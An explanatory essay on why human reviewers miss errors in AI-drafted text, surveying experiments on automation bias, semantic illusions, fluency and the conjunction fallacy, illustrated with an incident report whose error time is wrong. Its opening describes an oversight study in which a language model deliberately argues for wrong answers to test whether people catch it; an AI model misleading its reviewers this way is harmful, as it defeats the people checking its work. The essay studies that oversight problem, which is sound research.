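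The model had got exactly one of each participant's four questions wrong, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these cases (37.5%). Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also missed the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the correct option, so the participant could succeed by agreeing with it. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by asking about it in different ways, or both. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose falsehoods were consistent with one another.

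An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had seemed more encouraging because people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants who got a question right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On a second task, answering questions about long stories, conversation length made no significant difference.

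They suggest that participants answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. The transcripts don't prove this, because people tend to talk longer about harder questions, so shorter conversations would go with right answers under many strategies. But this strategy could produce the result. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 70%, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they will get 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, or 82%. If a later model also knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. And on questions where the person defers, the strategy never catches an error, however good the model is.

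### The same mistake under two names

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the effect of an AI label from the effect of the answer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which they attributed to either a colleague or an algorithm. The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of its five parts correct, for which the fair mark was 8, and the rest saw work with only one part correct, for which it was 2. The teachers received a list of which parts were correct and then gave their own mark.

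The list largely rules out ignorance as an explanation. The two versions differed only in the label, so fluency and coherence can't explain any difference in the results. The figures below are the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Suggested mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an algorithm |
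|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. It had no significant effect for lenient marks. The range of plausible values for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but the two groups differed significantly when analyzed together.

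General automation bias would lead teachers to accept an algorithm's mistakes whether it graded too harshly or too leniently. The researchers' explanation is that harshness made the algorithm look competent. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human grader in both cases, and they gave these ratings after choosing a mark.

The AI label also accounts for only a small part of the error. Even when teachers believed a colleague had given the mark, they ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away from a fair mark they could have worked out by counting. The rest of the error must have another cause, such as a pull towards the first number they saw, or a view that a fair mark involves more than the number of correct parts. Several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account.

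### Doctors with good and bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

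Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The course evidently didn't fully protect them from being misled, but without an untrained comparison group, we can't tell whether it helped.

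The trial also had no group working without AI. On the three flawed cases, one group had the right answer available and the other had a wrong one, so part of the difference between them may come from the right answer helping the first group. Measuring how much the wrong answers harmed physicians' performance would require a comparison with physicians working without AI.

An experiment with radiologists suggests that wrong advice can do a lot of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions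 were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, so some trust in it was reasonable. But 12 of the next 40 were wrong, and many radiologists evidently went on trusting it.

The radiologists saw only a suggested category, so people can defer heavily to a machine even when it gives them no fluent explanation or story. The review says fluent, confident language could plausibly make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

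Doctors can also trust an AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Many physicians who could have gotten good advice from the model must have either not asked for it or not followed it.

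Ordinary clinical work may also differ from these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tested whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not reveal occasional errors that doctors accepted, or cases where the chatbot wrote what the doctor would have written anyway.

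### Answering first

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments became more confident in wrong answers even though they all recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. Since everyone did this, the experiments can't show whether the remedy helped a little. But these first answers were mostly guesses, and only 55% were right in the experiment with GPT-3.5, so participants had little reason to doubt the AI when it disagreed with them.

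Research before seeing the AI's answer should be more useful, because it gives the reviewer an independent judgement to compare with it. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 73% of two-way questions, like the ten unassisted people, and the AI is right on 75%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 38.5% of the questions, and these will include 73% of the AI's errors. When they agree, they will be right 89% of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because some questions are hard for everyone and their errors will overlap more than this. A disagreement is a reason to check further rather than to overrule the AI automatically, since in this example the AI is right in slightly more than half of those cases.

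Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested with 70 doctors in the United States whether it matters when they see an AI's analysis. One group read a GPT-4 system's analysis before giving their own. The other group worked through the case with conventional resources and recorded their answers before seeing the AI's. In both groups, the system also compared the two analyses and commented on where they differed.

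Doctors who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than 82%. They did score significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points, so answering first was a real disadvantage there. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that led doctors to follow it more closely would probably have raised their average. The trial does not show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

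The study also revealed a problem with the AI's independence. Doctors who answered first typed their diagnoses into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case separately. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have anchored on what the doctor had written, so its agreement was weaker evidence for the diagnoses than it appeared. An AI meant to give a second opinion should analyse the case before it sees the doctor's diagnoses.

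### Hiding the answer, and warning about it

Hiding the AI's answer would prevent it from influencing the reviewer's research, but would also remove its help. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, the ten people who worked without AI matched the others on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing an AI's answer lowers the best researchers' scores and raises the worst researchers' scores. Ten people are too few to establish this, but if true, it would be a reason to let skilled reviewers work unaided first and to show weaker ones the answer sooner.

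Warnings take less effort, but their effects are modest. The Boston University researchers gave students two warnings about ChatGPT, and only the one about summaries led to significantly more checking. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the message had been "overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks". More checking also doesn't necessarily catch more errors, as the freelancers' 16 hours of research show.

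The warning's content probably matters. Telling reviewers that an AI is sometimes wrong doesn't help them distinguish its false answers from its true ones. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew throughout that some answers were wrong. If a warning names a specific weakness, reviewers at least know where to look, though they still have to believe the warning and have time to act on it.

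Attitudes to AI also matter. Scientific American describes an experiment in which participants classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. Among participants who believed the guidance came from an AI, those who felt positive about AI did worse than those who didn't. Attitudes to AI had no such effect among participants who believed it came from humans. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that feedback after each answer and cash for correct answers both reduced deference to a faulty AI, although neither eliminated it. Feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is, but it is scarce in ordinary reviewing because reviewers can't be told about errors that nobody has found.

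The reviewer of the incident report can use the draft without simply trusting it. Before opening it, the reviewer can find the first error in the log and write down its time, 02:02. The draft's time of 02:12 fits the rest of its story but conflicts with the reviewer's note. This works only for questions the reviewer knows to ask in advance. Just after an outage, it is easy to think of asking when it started, but a reviewer is much less likely to think of asking about the backup.

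## Reading line by line

If the reviewer of the incident report didn't prepare for an error, they have to notice it as they read. They may already know enough to do so. An engineer who was on call that night, or who has seen the backup schedule, knows things that the draft leaves out or gets wrong. But people don't always use what they know while reading.

### Where to bury the survivors

In 1993 the psychologists Barton and Sanford included a question in a short questionnaire about social issues that asked where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Survivors are alive, but many people answered without noticing the problem. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports that 33% noticed it when the question was about a plane crash and 80% when it was about a bicycle crash.

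Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists the results for each wording of the question:

| Wording | Noticed, plane crash | Noticed, bicycle crash |
|---|---|---|
| Crash mentioned early, passive verb | 26% | 80% |
| Crash mentioned early, active verb | 44% | 73% |
| Crash mentioned late, passive verb | 31% | 73% |
| Crash mentioned late, active verb | 46% | 93% |

The gap ranges from 29 to 54 points, so it doesn't depend on one phrasing.

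This is close to the test proposed earlier, which keeps the false words and changes the text around them. All the participants presumably knew that survivors are alive, so ignorance can't explain the gap. Both groups saw the question in the same kind of questionnaire, so haste and trust shouldn't have differed much either. The main difference was how well the word "survivors" fit the story, since news of a plane crash usually mentions survivors, but people seldom speak of the survivors of a bicycle crash.

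The evidence still comes from only one question with one odd word. The participants were filling in a questionnaire and nobody had told them to look for mistakes, whereas a reviewer of a manuscript with planted errors would be looking for them. All the participants saw a faulty question, so there is no false-alarm rate. Burial is also an odd thing to ask about after two cyclists collide, so some people may have reread the question for that reason and only then noticed the word "survivors".

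Another of Barton and Sanford's experiments avoids this last problem by using an air crash throughout. When people read only that there had been an air crash with many survivors, or read that along with irrelevant details, 76% noticed the mistake. When the scenario included information relevant to choosing a burial place, only 49% did. That information gave readers a question to work out, though it didn't make burying living people any more sensible. The halved connection limit may do the same for readers of the incident report, who can work out how it caused the time-outs and never ask when the errors began.

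### Similar words and familiar scenes

A semantic illusion occurs when someone misses a wrong word despite knowing the right one. In the best-known example, from 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most said two, although they knew the ark was Noah's.

Erickson and Mattson thought the names were too alike. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament leaders who received messages from God. When the researchers replaced Moses with Nixon, almost everyone noticed. Lynne Reder and her colleagues developed this idea into the theory of partial matching, in which a reader retrieves the stored fact, compares it roughly with the sentence, and accepts the sentence if enough features match.

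If that is right, having the correct fact fresh in mind should help less than expected, because the reader still compares it only roughly. Reder and Kusbit tested this by having people study the relevant facts just before the questions. Studying made answers faster and more accurate overall, but Büttner reports that people still fell for 31% of the faulty questions, compared with 35% without studying. In a later experiment, Kamas, Reder and Ayers first asked a question that brought out a difference between the two men, such as which sea Moses parted. People then noticed 70% of the errors, compared with 58% after an irrelevant question. A question about something the two men had in common made no difference.

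Sanford's explanation gives the scene a larger role. Readers quickly relate a text to a familiar kind of situation, such as a plane crash, and look closely only at words that seem out of place in it. Barton and Sanford tested this with the phrase "surviving dead". Only 23% of readers objected to burying the surviving dead, compared with 60% who objected to burying the survivors. The word "dead" fits a burial so well that readers apparently didn't examine the phrase closely. Partial matching doesn't easily explain this result, because the phrase contradicts itself and readers don't need to retrieve any fact to see that.

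The explanations are compatible, and Hannon and Daneman varied both factors in one experiment in 2001. Büttner gives these rates of correct responses:

| | Strong context | Weak context |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word closely related to the right one | 53% | 56% |
| Wrong word loosely related to the right one | 64% | 68% |

A closely related word lowered people's hit rate by 11 or 12 points, and a strong context lowered it by only 3 or 4. The context effect is far smaller than the gap between Barton and Sanford's plane and bicycle scenes. Perhaps those scenes differed more than Hannon and Daneman's strong and weak contexts did, or Barton and Sanford's single question was unusually good at fooling people. Fit with the surroundings seems to lower the hit rate, but the size of the effect varies widely across these experiments.

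Both effects would make the false time in the incident report harder to catch, because it differs from the true time by one digit and comes just after the release that the report gives as the cause.

### Reading carefully and still missing it

Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud. Of those who later showed that they knew the right name, 81% missed the error despite having said "Moses". This ruled out the explanation that people skip over the wrong word.

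Readers don't seem to be silently correcting the question out of politeness either. In many of the experiments, the instructions warned them that some questions were faulty and asked them to report any they found. They still missed many, and Barton and Sanford's participants were surprised when they learned what they had overlooked.

Reading too fast doesn't fully explain why people miss errors, either. Van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people took longer to accept a false statement than to reject one. Reder and Kusbit timed individual words and also found that people read more slowly when they missed the error. These results don't show that taking more time does harm, because difficult items might cause both slow reading and mistakes. But they are evidence against the idea that readers who missed the wrong word had hardly looked at it.

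Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, measured how much extra time helps people spot faulty questions. They gave 100 Americans 20 trivia questions, half of them faulty, and told them to choose "This question can't be answered in this form" for the faulty ones. Participants first had to answer each question within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. They then answered it again with no time limit and nothing to remember.

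Participants identified 20.4% of the faulty questions at first and 35.9% on a second attempt without time pressure, so haste explains some of the misses. Lack of knowledge can explain only a few, since participants answered 92% of the sound questions correctly by the end. Even with a warning and unlimited time, they missed nearly two-thirds of the faulty questions.

### The case that readers check as they go

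Other psychologists have a much better opinion of readers. They think readers routinely check each new piece of information against earlier text and their own knowledge, whether or not they mean to. They consider this checking, called validation, part of understanding a text.

Plenty of evidence supports this view. Richter and Singer's *Discourse updating* describes a story in which a woman called Mary orders a cheeseburger. People read that sentence more slowly if they have already read that Mary is a vegetarian than if they have read that she loves junk food. Researchers have found similar delays when a character is in the wrong place or an event happens at the wrong time. Readers slow down in these cases even though no one has asked them to look for contradictions.

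Other experiments suggest that readers can't help judging whether a sentence is true. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, review studies in which people read true or false sentences while doing an unrelated task, such as judging the colour of a word. False sentences make it harder to respond positively in that task, much as the word "red" printed in blue makes it harder to name the ink colour. This interference would be hard to explain if people considered truth only when they chose to.

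Validation may catch even errors that fit the story if the reader knows the facts. In *Validation Processes and Reading Purpose*, van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022) used texts about well-known historical events. One sentence in each text was either true or false and either agreed or conflicted with what came before it, giving the same four combinations as the incident report examples at the start. Wertgen and Richter summarise an earlier experiment with similar texts, in which readers slowed down on sentences that conflicted with the text or with their knowledge, but only conflicts with their knowledge also slowed them on the next sentence.

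Readers may also partly detect semantic illusions. Williams, Cook and O'Brien found that errors like the Moses one slowed people down in short stories even when people didn't report noticing them. Beucler and colleagues found that people who gave the wrong answer to a faulty question were less confident in it than people were in their answers to sound questions.

Not all studies agree. Daneman and colleagues found no difference in readers' eye movements between errors the readers missed and correct words in the same place. Bohan found some signs that readers had registered the errors they missed, but considered this evidence weak and in need of replication.

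### A pause is not a flag

Even if validation works as its supporters believe, a reviewer who slows down for a fraction of a second at an error still has to report it to help whoever reads the review. In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) tested whether readers become aware of the inconsistencies that slow them down.

In their first experiment, people read inconsistent sentences more slowly than consistent ones, as expected. In the second, people had to judge whether the same sentences were consistent with the text, and they overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions. People did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones, so those in the second experiment had probably taken in the relevant facts but failed to use them.

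These were clashing errors, which are supposed to be easy to catch, and the participants were looking for them. Reviewers miss so many clashing and story-consistent errors that the difference in how often they catch each kind may be smaller than it seems.

O'Brien and Cook's theory of validation suggests how a reader can check a sentence and still miss the error. It describes three overlapping processes: the words first activate related memories, the reader then connects these with the text, and finally the reader checks the connections against whatever knowledge is available. The reader moves on once the sentence makes enough sense, a point O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold. The checking continues in the background, so the reader may notice a problem only during the next sentence or not at all.

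On this theory, a falsehood that fits the story makes sense quickly, so the reader soon moves on, and it tends to bring to mind knowledge that agrees with it. An engineer who reads "Errors rose from 02:12" thinks of the release at 02:10, and perhaps of other releases that went badly, but nothing in the sentence reminds them of a backup. The theory explains why fit could matter even to people who know the truth, but researchers usually infer the threshold from the same reading times it is meant to explain.

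Trust in the speaker may also affect validation, but it isn't clear which way. Wertgen and Richter had characters in short stories make obviously false claims, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. In one experiment, readers rated both the claim and the character lower when the character was an expert. In another, readers slowed down more at the false claim when it came from an expert. Foy and colleagues used a less obvious falsehood, a party guest's claim that there were wolves in the yard. Readers read it faster when the guest was sober than when he or she was on drugs. Perhaps a credible source makes a doubtful claim more acceptable and a plainly false one more surprising. A polished incident report from a trusted model is likely to contain more doubtful claims than plainly false ones.

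### When easy reading feels like truth

Fluency affects whether people believe a statement, regardless of how well it fits a story. Song and Schwarz (2008) review several such effects in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*. In one experiment, people were more likely to believe that Osorno is a city in Chile when the colours of the print made the sentence easy to read. In another, people found sayings more convincing when they rhymed.

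Repetition has a similar effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and that people take that ease as a sign of truth.

Knowing the facts gives readers limited protection against falsehoods. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false claim, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots, made it seem truer even to people who knew the right word, kilt. Errors in fiction can also displace correct answers. In a 2013 experiment that Richter and Singer describe, Fazio and others tested people's general knowledge and two weeks later had them read stories containing errors, such as that Newton invented the theory of relativity. People then gave the story's wrong answer to about a fifth of the questions they had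 originally answered correctly, and to about a tenth of those they had answered correctly with high confidence.

Still, knowledge offers some protection, as four-fifths of those correct answers survived. Richter and Singer also discuss a well-known experiment in which people learned invented statements, such as "A Twyrin is a doctor", labeled true or false. When distracted, people later mistook false statements for true ones. But they knew nothing about Twyrins to check the statements against, and Richter and colleagues found that this bias disappears when readers can judge a statement against what they already know.

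Relying on fluency can also be reasonable. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argue that fluency is a useful guide to truth as long as people mostly encounter true statements. A fact usually has one true version and many false ones, so people hear the true version most often. Suppose a reader has already seen 60% of the true statements they come across and 20% of the false ones. Familiarity is then three times as likely with a true statement, so it raises a 0.5 probability that a statement is true to 0.75.

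Treating ease of reading as a sign of truth works well for claims people hear from many sources, but it fails on a document with one author. A language model can write true and false sentences equally smoothly, in which case smoothness is no evidence of truth (a likelihood ratio of 1). It can also repeat a detail, such as the time 02:12, until the detail feels familiar.

There is some evidence that people judging AI answers rely on such cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the assessors relied more on surface features and accepted well-written errors as credible. But both the tasks and the scoring methods changed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of fluency.

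### Getting lost in the story

Readers who are absorbed in a story may also stop questioning it. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this in 2000 by having 69 people read a story and mark its "false notes", the places where something contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. Readers who reported being more absorbed marked fewer.

This fits the idea that absorption makes people less vigilant, but the researchers measured absorption rather than controlling it, so people who keep noticing faults may find it hard to get absorbed. The number of marks can't be treated as a hit rate either, because a reader may mark fewer places by being less alert or by being less fussy. Few people get absorbed in an incident report, so the result is probably more relevant to memoirs, witness statements and news features.

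A causal story can keep influencing readers after it has been corrected, even if they were never absorbed in it. Richter and Singer describe a 1988 experiment in which people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. People remembered the correction, but when asked about the fire, they mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had never seen the correction. Johnson and Seifert later found that the correction worked better when they supplied another cause, arson.

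Catching the false time in the incident report may therefore not be enough. If the reviewer corrects it to 02:02 but changes nothing else, the release will still be the only cause the report mentions, and readers may keep blaming it. A note that the nightly backup started at 02:00 would give them another possible cause.

### Telling readers to look for errors

General encouragement to read carefully doesn't help much. Van Moort and colleagues asked some people to read as if they were studying and others to read for general understanding. The two groups read at different speeds overall, but there was no evidence that the instruction changed how they responded to false or inconsistent sentences.

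Specific instructions seem to work better. Van Moort and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Rapp and colleagues asked people to correct or highlight inaccuracies while reading stories. On later tests, these people were less influenced by the stories' false claims than people who had read only to understand. The tests measured only this later influence, so they don't show what share of the errors people caught while reading.

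Checking accuracy on first reading can also weaken the effect of repetition. In 2020 Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that repetition no longer made falsehoods seem truer to people who knew the facts if they had judged whether each statement was true when they first read it. This early check didn't help people who lacked the relevant knowledge. Reviewers should therefore judge each claim when they first read it, before it feels familiar, and should expect this to help only with subjects they know.

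Instructions that help readers catch more errors may also lead them to raise more false alarms. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues found that people missed 18.3% of semantic illusions when told to be accurate and 32.9% when told to be accurate and fast. They concluded that readers can choose to process a text more deeply. Kamas and colleagues compared people who only had to look for errors with people who also had to answer the questions. The first group caught more errors but also objected to more sound questions. A statistical analysis suggested that they had lowered their threshold for objecting without getting better at telling good questions from bad. A lower threshold may be worthwhile when a missed error would be serious, but it leaves more flags to check.

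Emphasis makes a clearer difference. In a French experiment, people noticed about 91% of errors in sentences built like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and about 66% when the sentence stressed the animals instead. People also miss more errors in the less prominent parts of a sentence. Büttner reports that when Baker and Wagner asked participants to underline false information in short paragraphs, the participants found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. A sentence such as "After errors rose at 02:12, the on-call engineer reverted the change" draws attention to the engineer and away from the time. A reviewer can counter this by writing out each background detail as its own sentence.

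### Does one error put readers on guard?

In *Reading Skill Text-Based Manipulation of The Coherence Threshold*, Sonia, Mills and O'Brien report that readers who meet one contradiction respond sooner to the next error. They put a Moses-type error near the end of short stories and timed 48 students in each of three experiments. Normally the error slowed the students only on the following sentence. If the story had contradicted itself earlier, they slowed down at the error itself. This happened even when the contradiction was about something unrelated, and when six extra lines separated it from the error.

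Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, found no such benefit from surface errors. They added typos to questions like the Moses one or left words out, and this seemed to distract people from the error in meaning. The two studies measured different things, since Sonia and colleagues recorded reading times and not whether anyone reported the error. Together, they suggest that a contradiction may be a useful warning but a spelling mistake is not. Editors may therefore help fact-checkers by correcting the spelling before passing a draft on.

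### Hard-to-read type

If easy reading hides errors, making a text harder to read might expose them. Song and Schwarz tested this by printing the Moses question in either black Arial or a grey script typeface. Of the students who read it in Arial, 15 of 17 (88%) wrongly answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) who read it in the script. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a question that mixed up Joshua and Jonah, the share giving the wrong answer fell from 47% to 23% when the text was harder to read.

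The script also made people worse at answering a question that contained no error. When the first group was asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88% of those reading Arial said Switzerland, compared with 53% of those reading the script. Song and Schwarz think that hard-to-read type makes people doubt whatever answer comes to mind first, which helps only if that answer is wrong. Most statements in an ordinary document are true, so a reviewer who doubted everything a little more would mostly be doubting true statements.

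Replications have given little support to the broader claim that hard-to-read type makes people think harder. An early experiment with 40 people found that hard type helped them solve misleading maths puzzles. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, Meyer and Frederick (2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. Across the more than 7,000 people involved, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy type and 1.42 with hard type (The Learning Scientists, *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving*, 2016). In *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021) also found no benefit for puzzles without numbers.

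Maths puzzles are not semantic illusions, and at least one small study has replicated the Moses result. Boskovic (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, tested 52 people online for a university class. With easy type 92% answered "two", and with hard type 69% did. The typeface made no significant difference to the question about Switzerland. But participants also had to type the name of the typeface, which may have drawn their attention to it. Each of these experiments also used only one faulty question. The effect could be real for semantic illusions, but the evidence is too weak to justify printing reports in hard-to-read type.

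### Asking about the detail itself

Turning doubtful sentences into direct questions seems more promising, because readers did well with such questions in Singer and colleagues' third experiment. The wording matters, though, because a question can presuppose the false detail. "How many animals did Moses take on the ark?" does this and directs the reader's attention to the number. In an experiment by Büttner in 2007, people failed to report 47.5% of errors placed in questions like this, compared with 31.3% in statements they had to judge true or false. "Who took the animals on the ark?" asks for the detail itself, and most people who fall for the illusion can answer it.

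These laboratory tasks weren't designed to test a method of review, but turning a claim into a question takes little effort. For the incident report, a reviewer could ask "When did errors begin to rise?", which leaves the time open. Asking "How far did errors rise after 02:12?" would repeat the draft's mistake. An engineer who was on call may remember the answer, and one who doesn't will know to check the monitoring log.

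## Estimating how probable a detailed account is

A reviewer who notices nothing wrong in the incident report still has to decide how far to believe it and which claims to check. Both decisions depend on how probable the claims seem. A good story can distort that judgement, because people often find an event more probable when they also read what caused it, even though the cause is one more thing that could be false.

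### The conjunction rule

Compare two statements about the outage:

> Errors rose from 02:12.
>
> Errors rose from 02:12 because the new configuration had halved a connection limit.

If the second statement is true, so is the first. But the first could be true without the second, for example if a disk failed at 02:12. So the second can't be more probable than the first. This is an instance of the conjunction rule that A and B together are never more probable than either alone, whether or not they are connected.

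The longer statement is still more satisfying because it explains why errors rose when they did and lets readers picture each step. Adding a detail that fits can make an account seem more plausible, but it can only lower the account's probability or leave it unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may make a case more convincing while making it less likely to be true.

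The rule applies to statements judged on the same evidence, but sometimes a detail is itself evidence. If one engineer says that errors rose "soon after two" and another says 02:12, the second has probably looked at the log and may deserve more trust. But a language model can give an exact time whether or not it has seen a log, so precision in its drafts is much weaker evidence of a source.

### The arithmetic of five claims

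A reviewer might give a probability of 0.95 to each of five claims in the report: the team released a new configuration at 02:10, errors began rising at 02:12, the change had halved a connection limit, the lower limit made requests time out, and reverting the change at 02:40 restored service. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77. There is therefore nearly a one in four chance that at least one is false, even though each looks safe on its own.

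Claims in a single account are rarely independent, but a reviewer who doesn't know how they are related can still work out limits on the probability that all of them are true. For example, an account might make five claims, each with a 0.05 chance of being false. If no two claims are ever false together, the chance that one of them is false is 0.25, so the probability that all five are true is 0.75. If the claims are always true or false together, that probability is 0.95. In general, the probability that every claim is true is at most the probability of the least probable claim. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the separate chances of error, or zero if that sum is more than 1.

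| Claims, each at 0.95 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Coherence can legitimately raise the probability within these bounds. If the release did halve the limit, time-outs become more likely, so a reviewer who accepts the earlier claims should have more confidence in the later ones. Suppose the first claim has a probability of 0.95, and each of the others has a probability of 0.98 if the claims before it are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.88 for the whole report. A coherent report can therefore be more probable than a list of unconnected claims, but it can't be more probable than its least probable claim.

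Reports average 0.25 false claims each in every case. The connections affect only how the errors are spread across reports. If errors never coincide, one report in four contains a single false claim, whereas if they always coincide, every claim is false in one report in twenty.

### Linda and the physicians

The conjunction fallacy is judging that A and B together are more probable than A alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. In each group tested, 85% to 90% of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability did little better than undergraduates who had taken none.

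The researchers then showed 142 other undergraduates only the two critical statements, and 85% still chose the longer one. When the researchers left out the description of Linda, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by how well each statement matched the description, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Feminism fits Linda's description, so adding it to the statement improves the match.

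Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the error. The researchers gave 103 physicians short cases, including one about a woman with a blood clot in the lungs after gallbladder surgery. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom of such a clot, and partial paralysis is a very unusual one. Across five cases, an average of 91% of physicians ranked a pair like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken the single symptom to mean that the patient had no others, 60 said they had assumed other symptoms were possible.

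### When the detail supplies a cause

Many of the details in an incident report are there to explain others, whereas Linda's feminism doesn't explain why she would work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiments are closer to incident reports in this respect.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was more than three times as high for the longer scenario. They found smaller differences for two other events, one of which they tested on 245 students. The table gives geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates.

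| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Judged by | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Steep rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version of an event. The online post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break therefore can't have taken it to mean a break without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman also think that separate groups show everyday reasoning more realistically, since people seldom see the two versions side by side. Reviewers seldom do either, and whoever reviews the incident report sees the failure and its supposed cause together.

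Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate that both events will happen, even though an invasion is unlikely.

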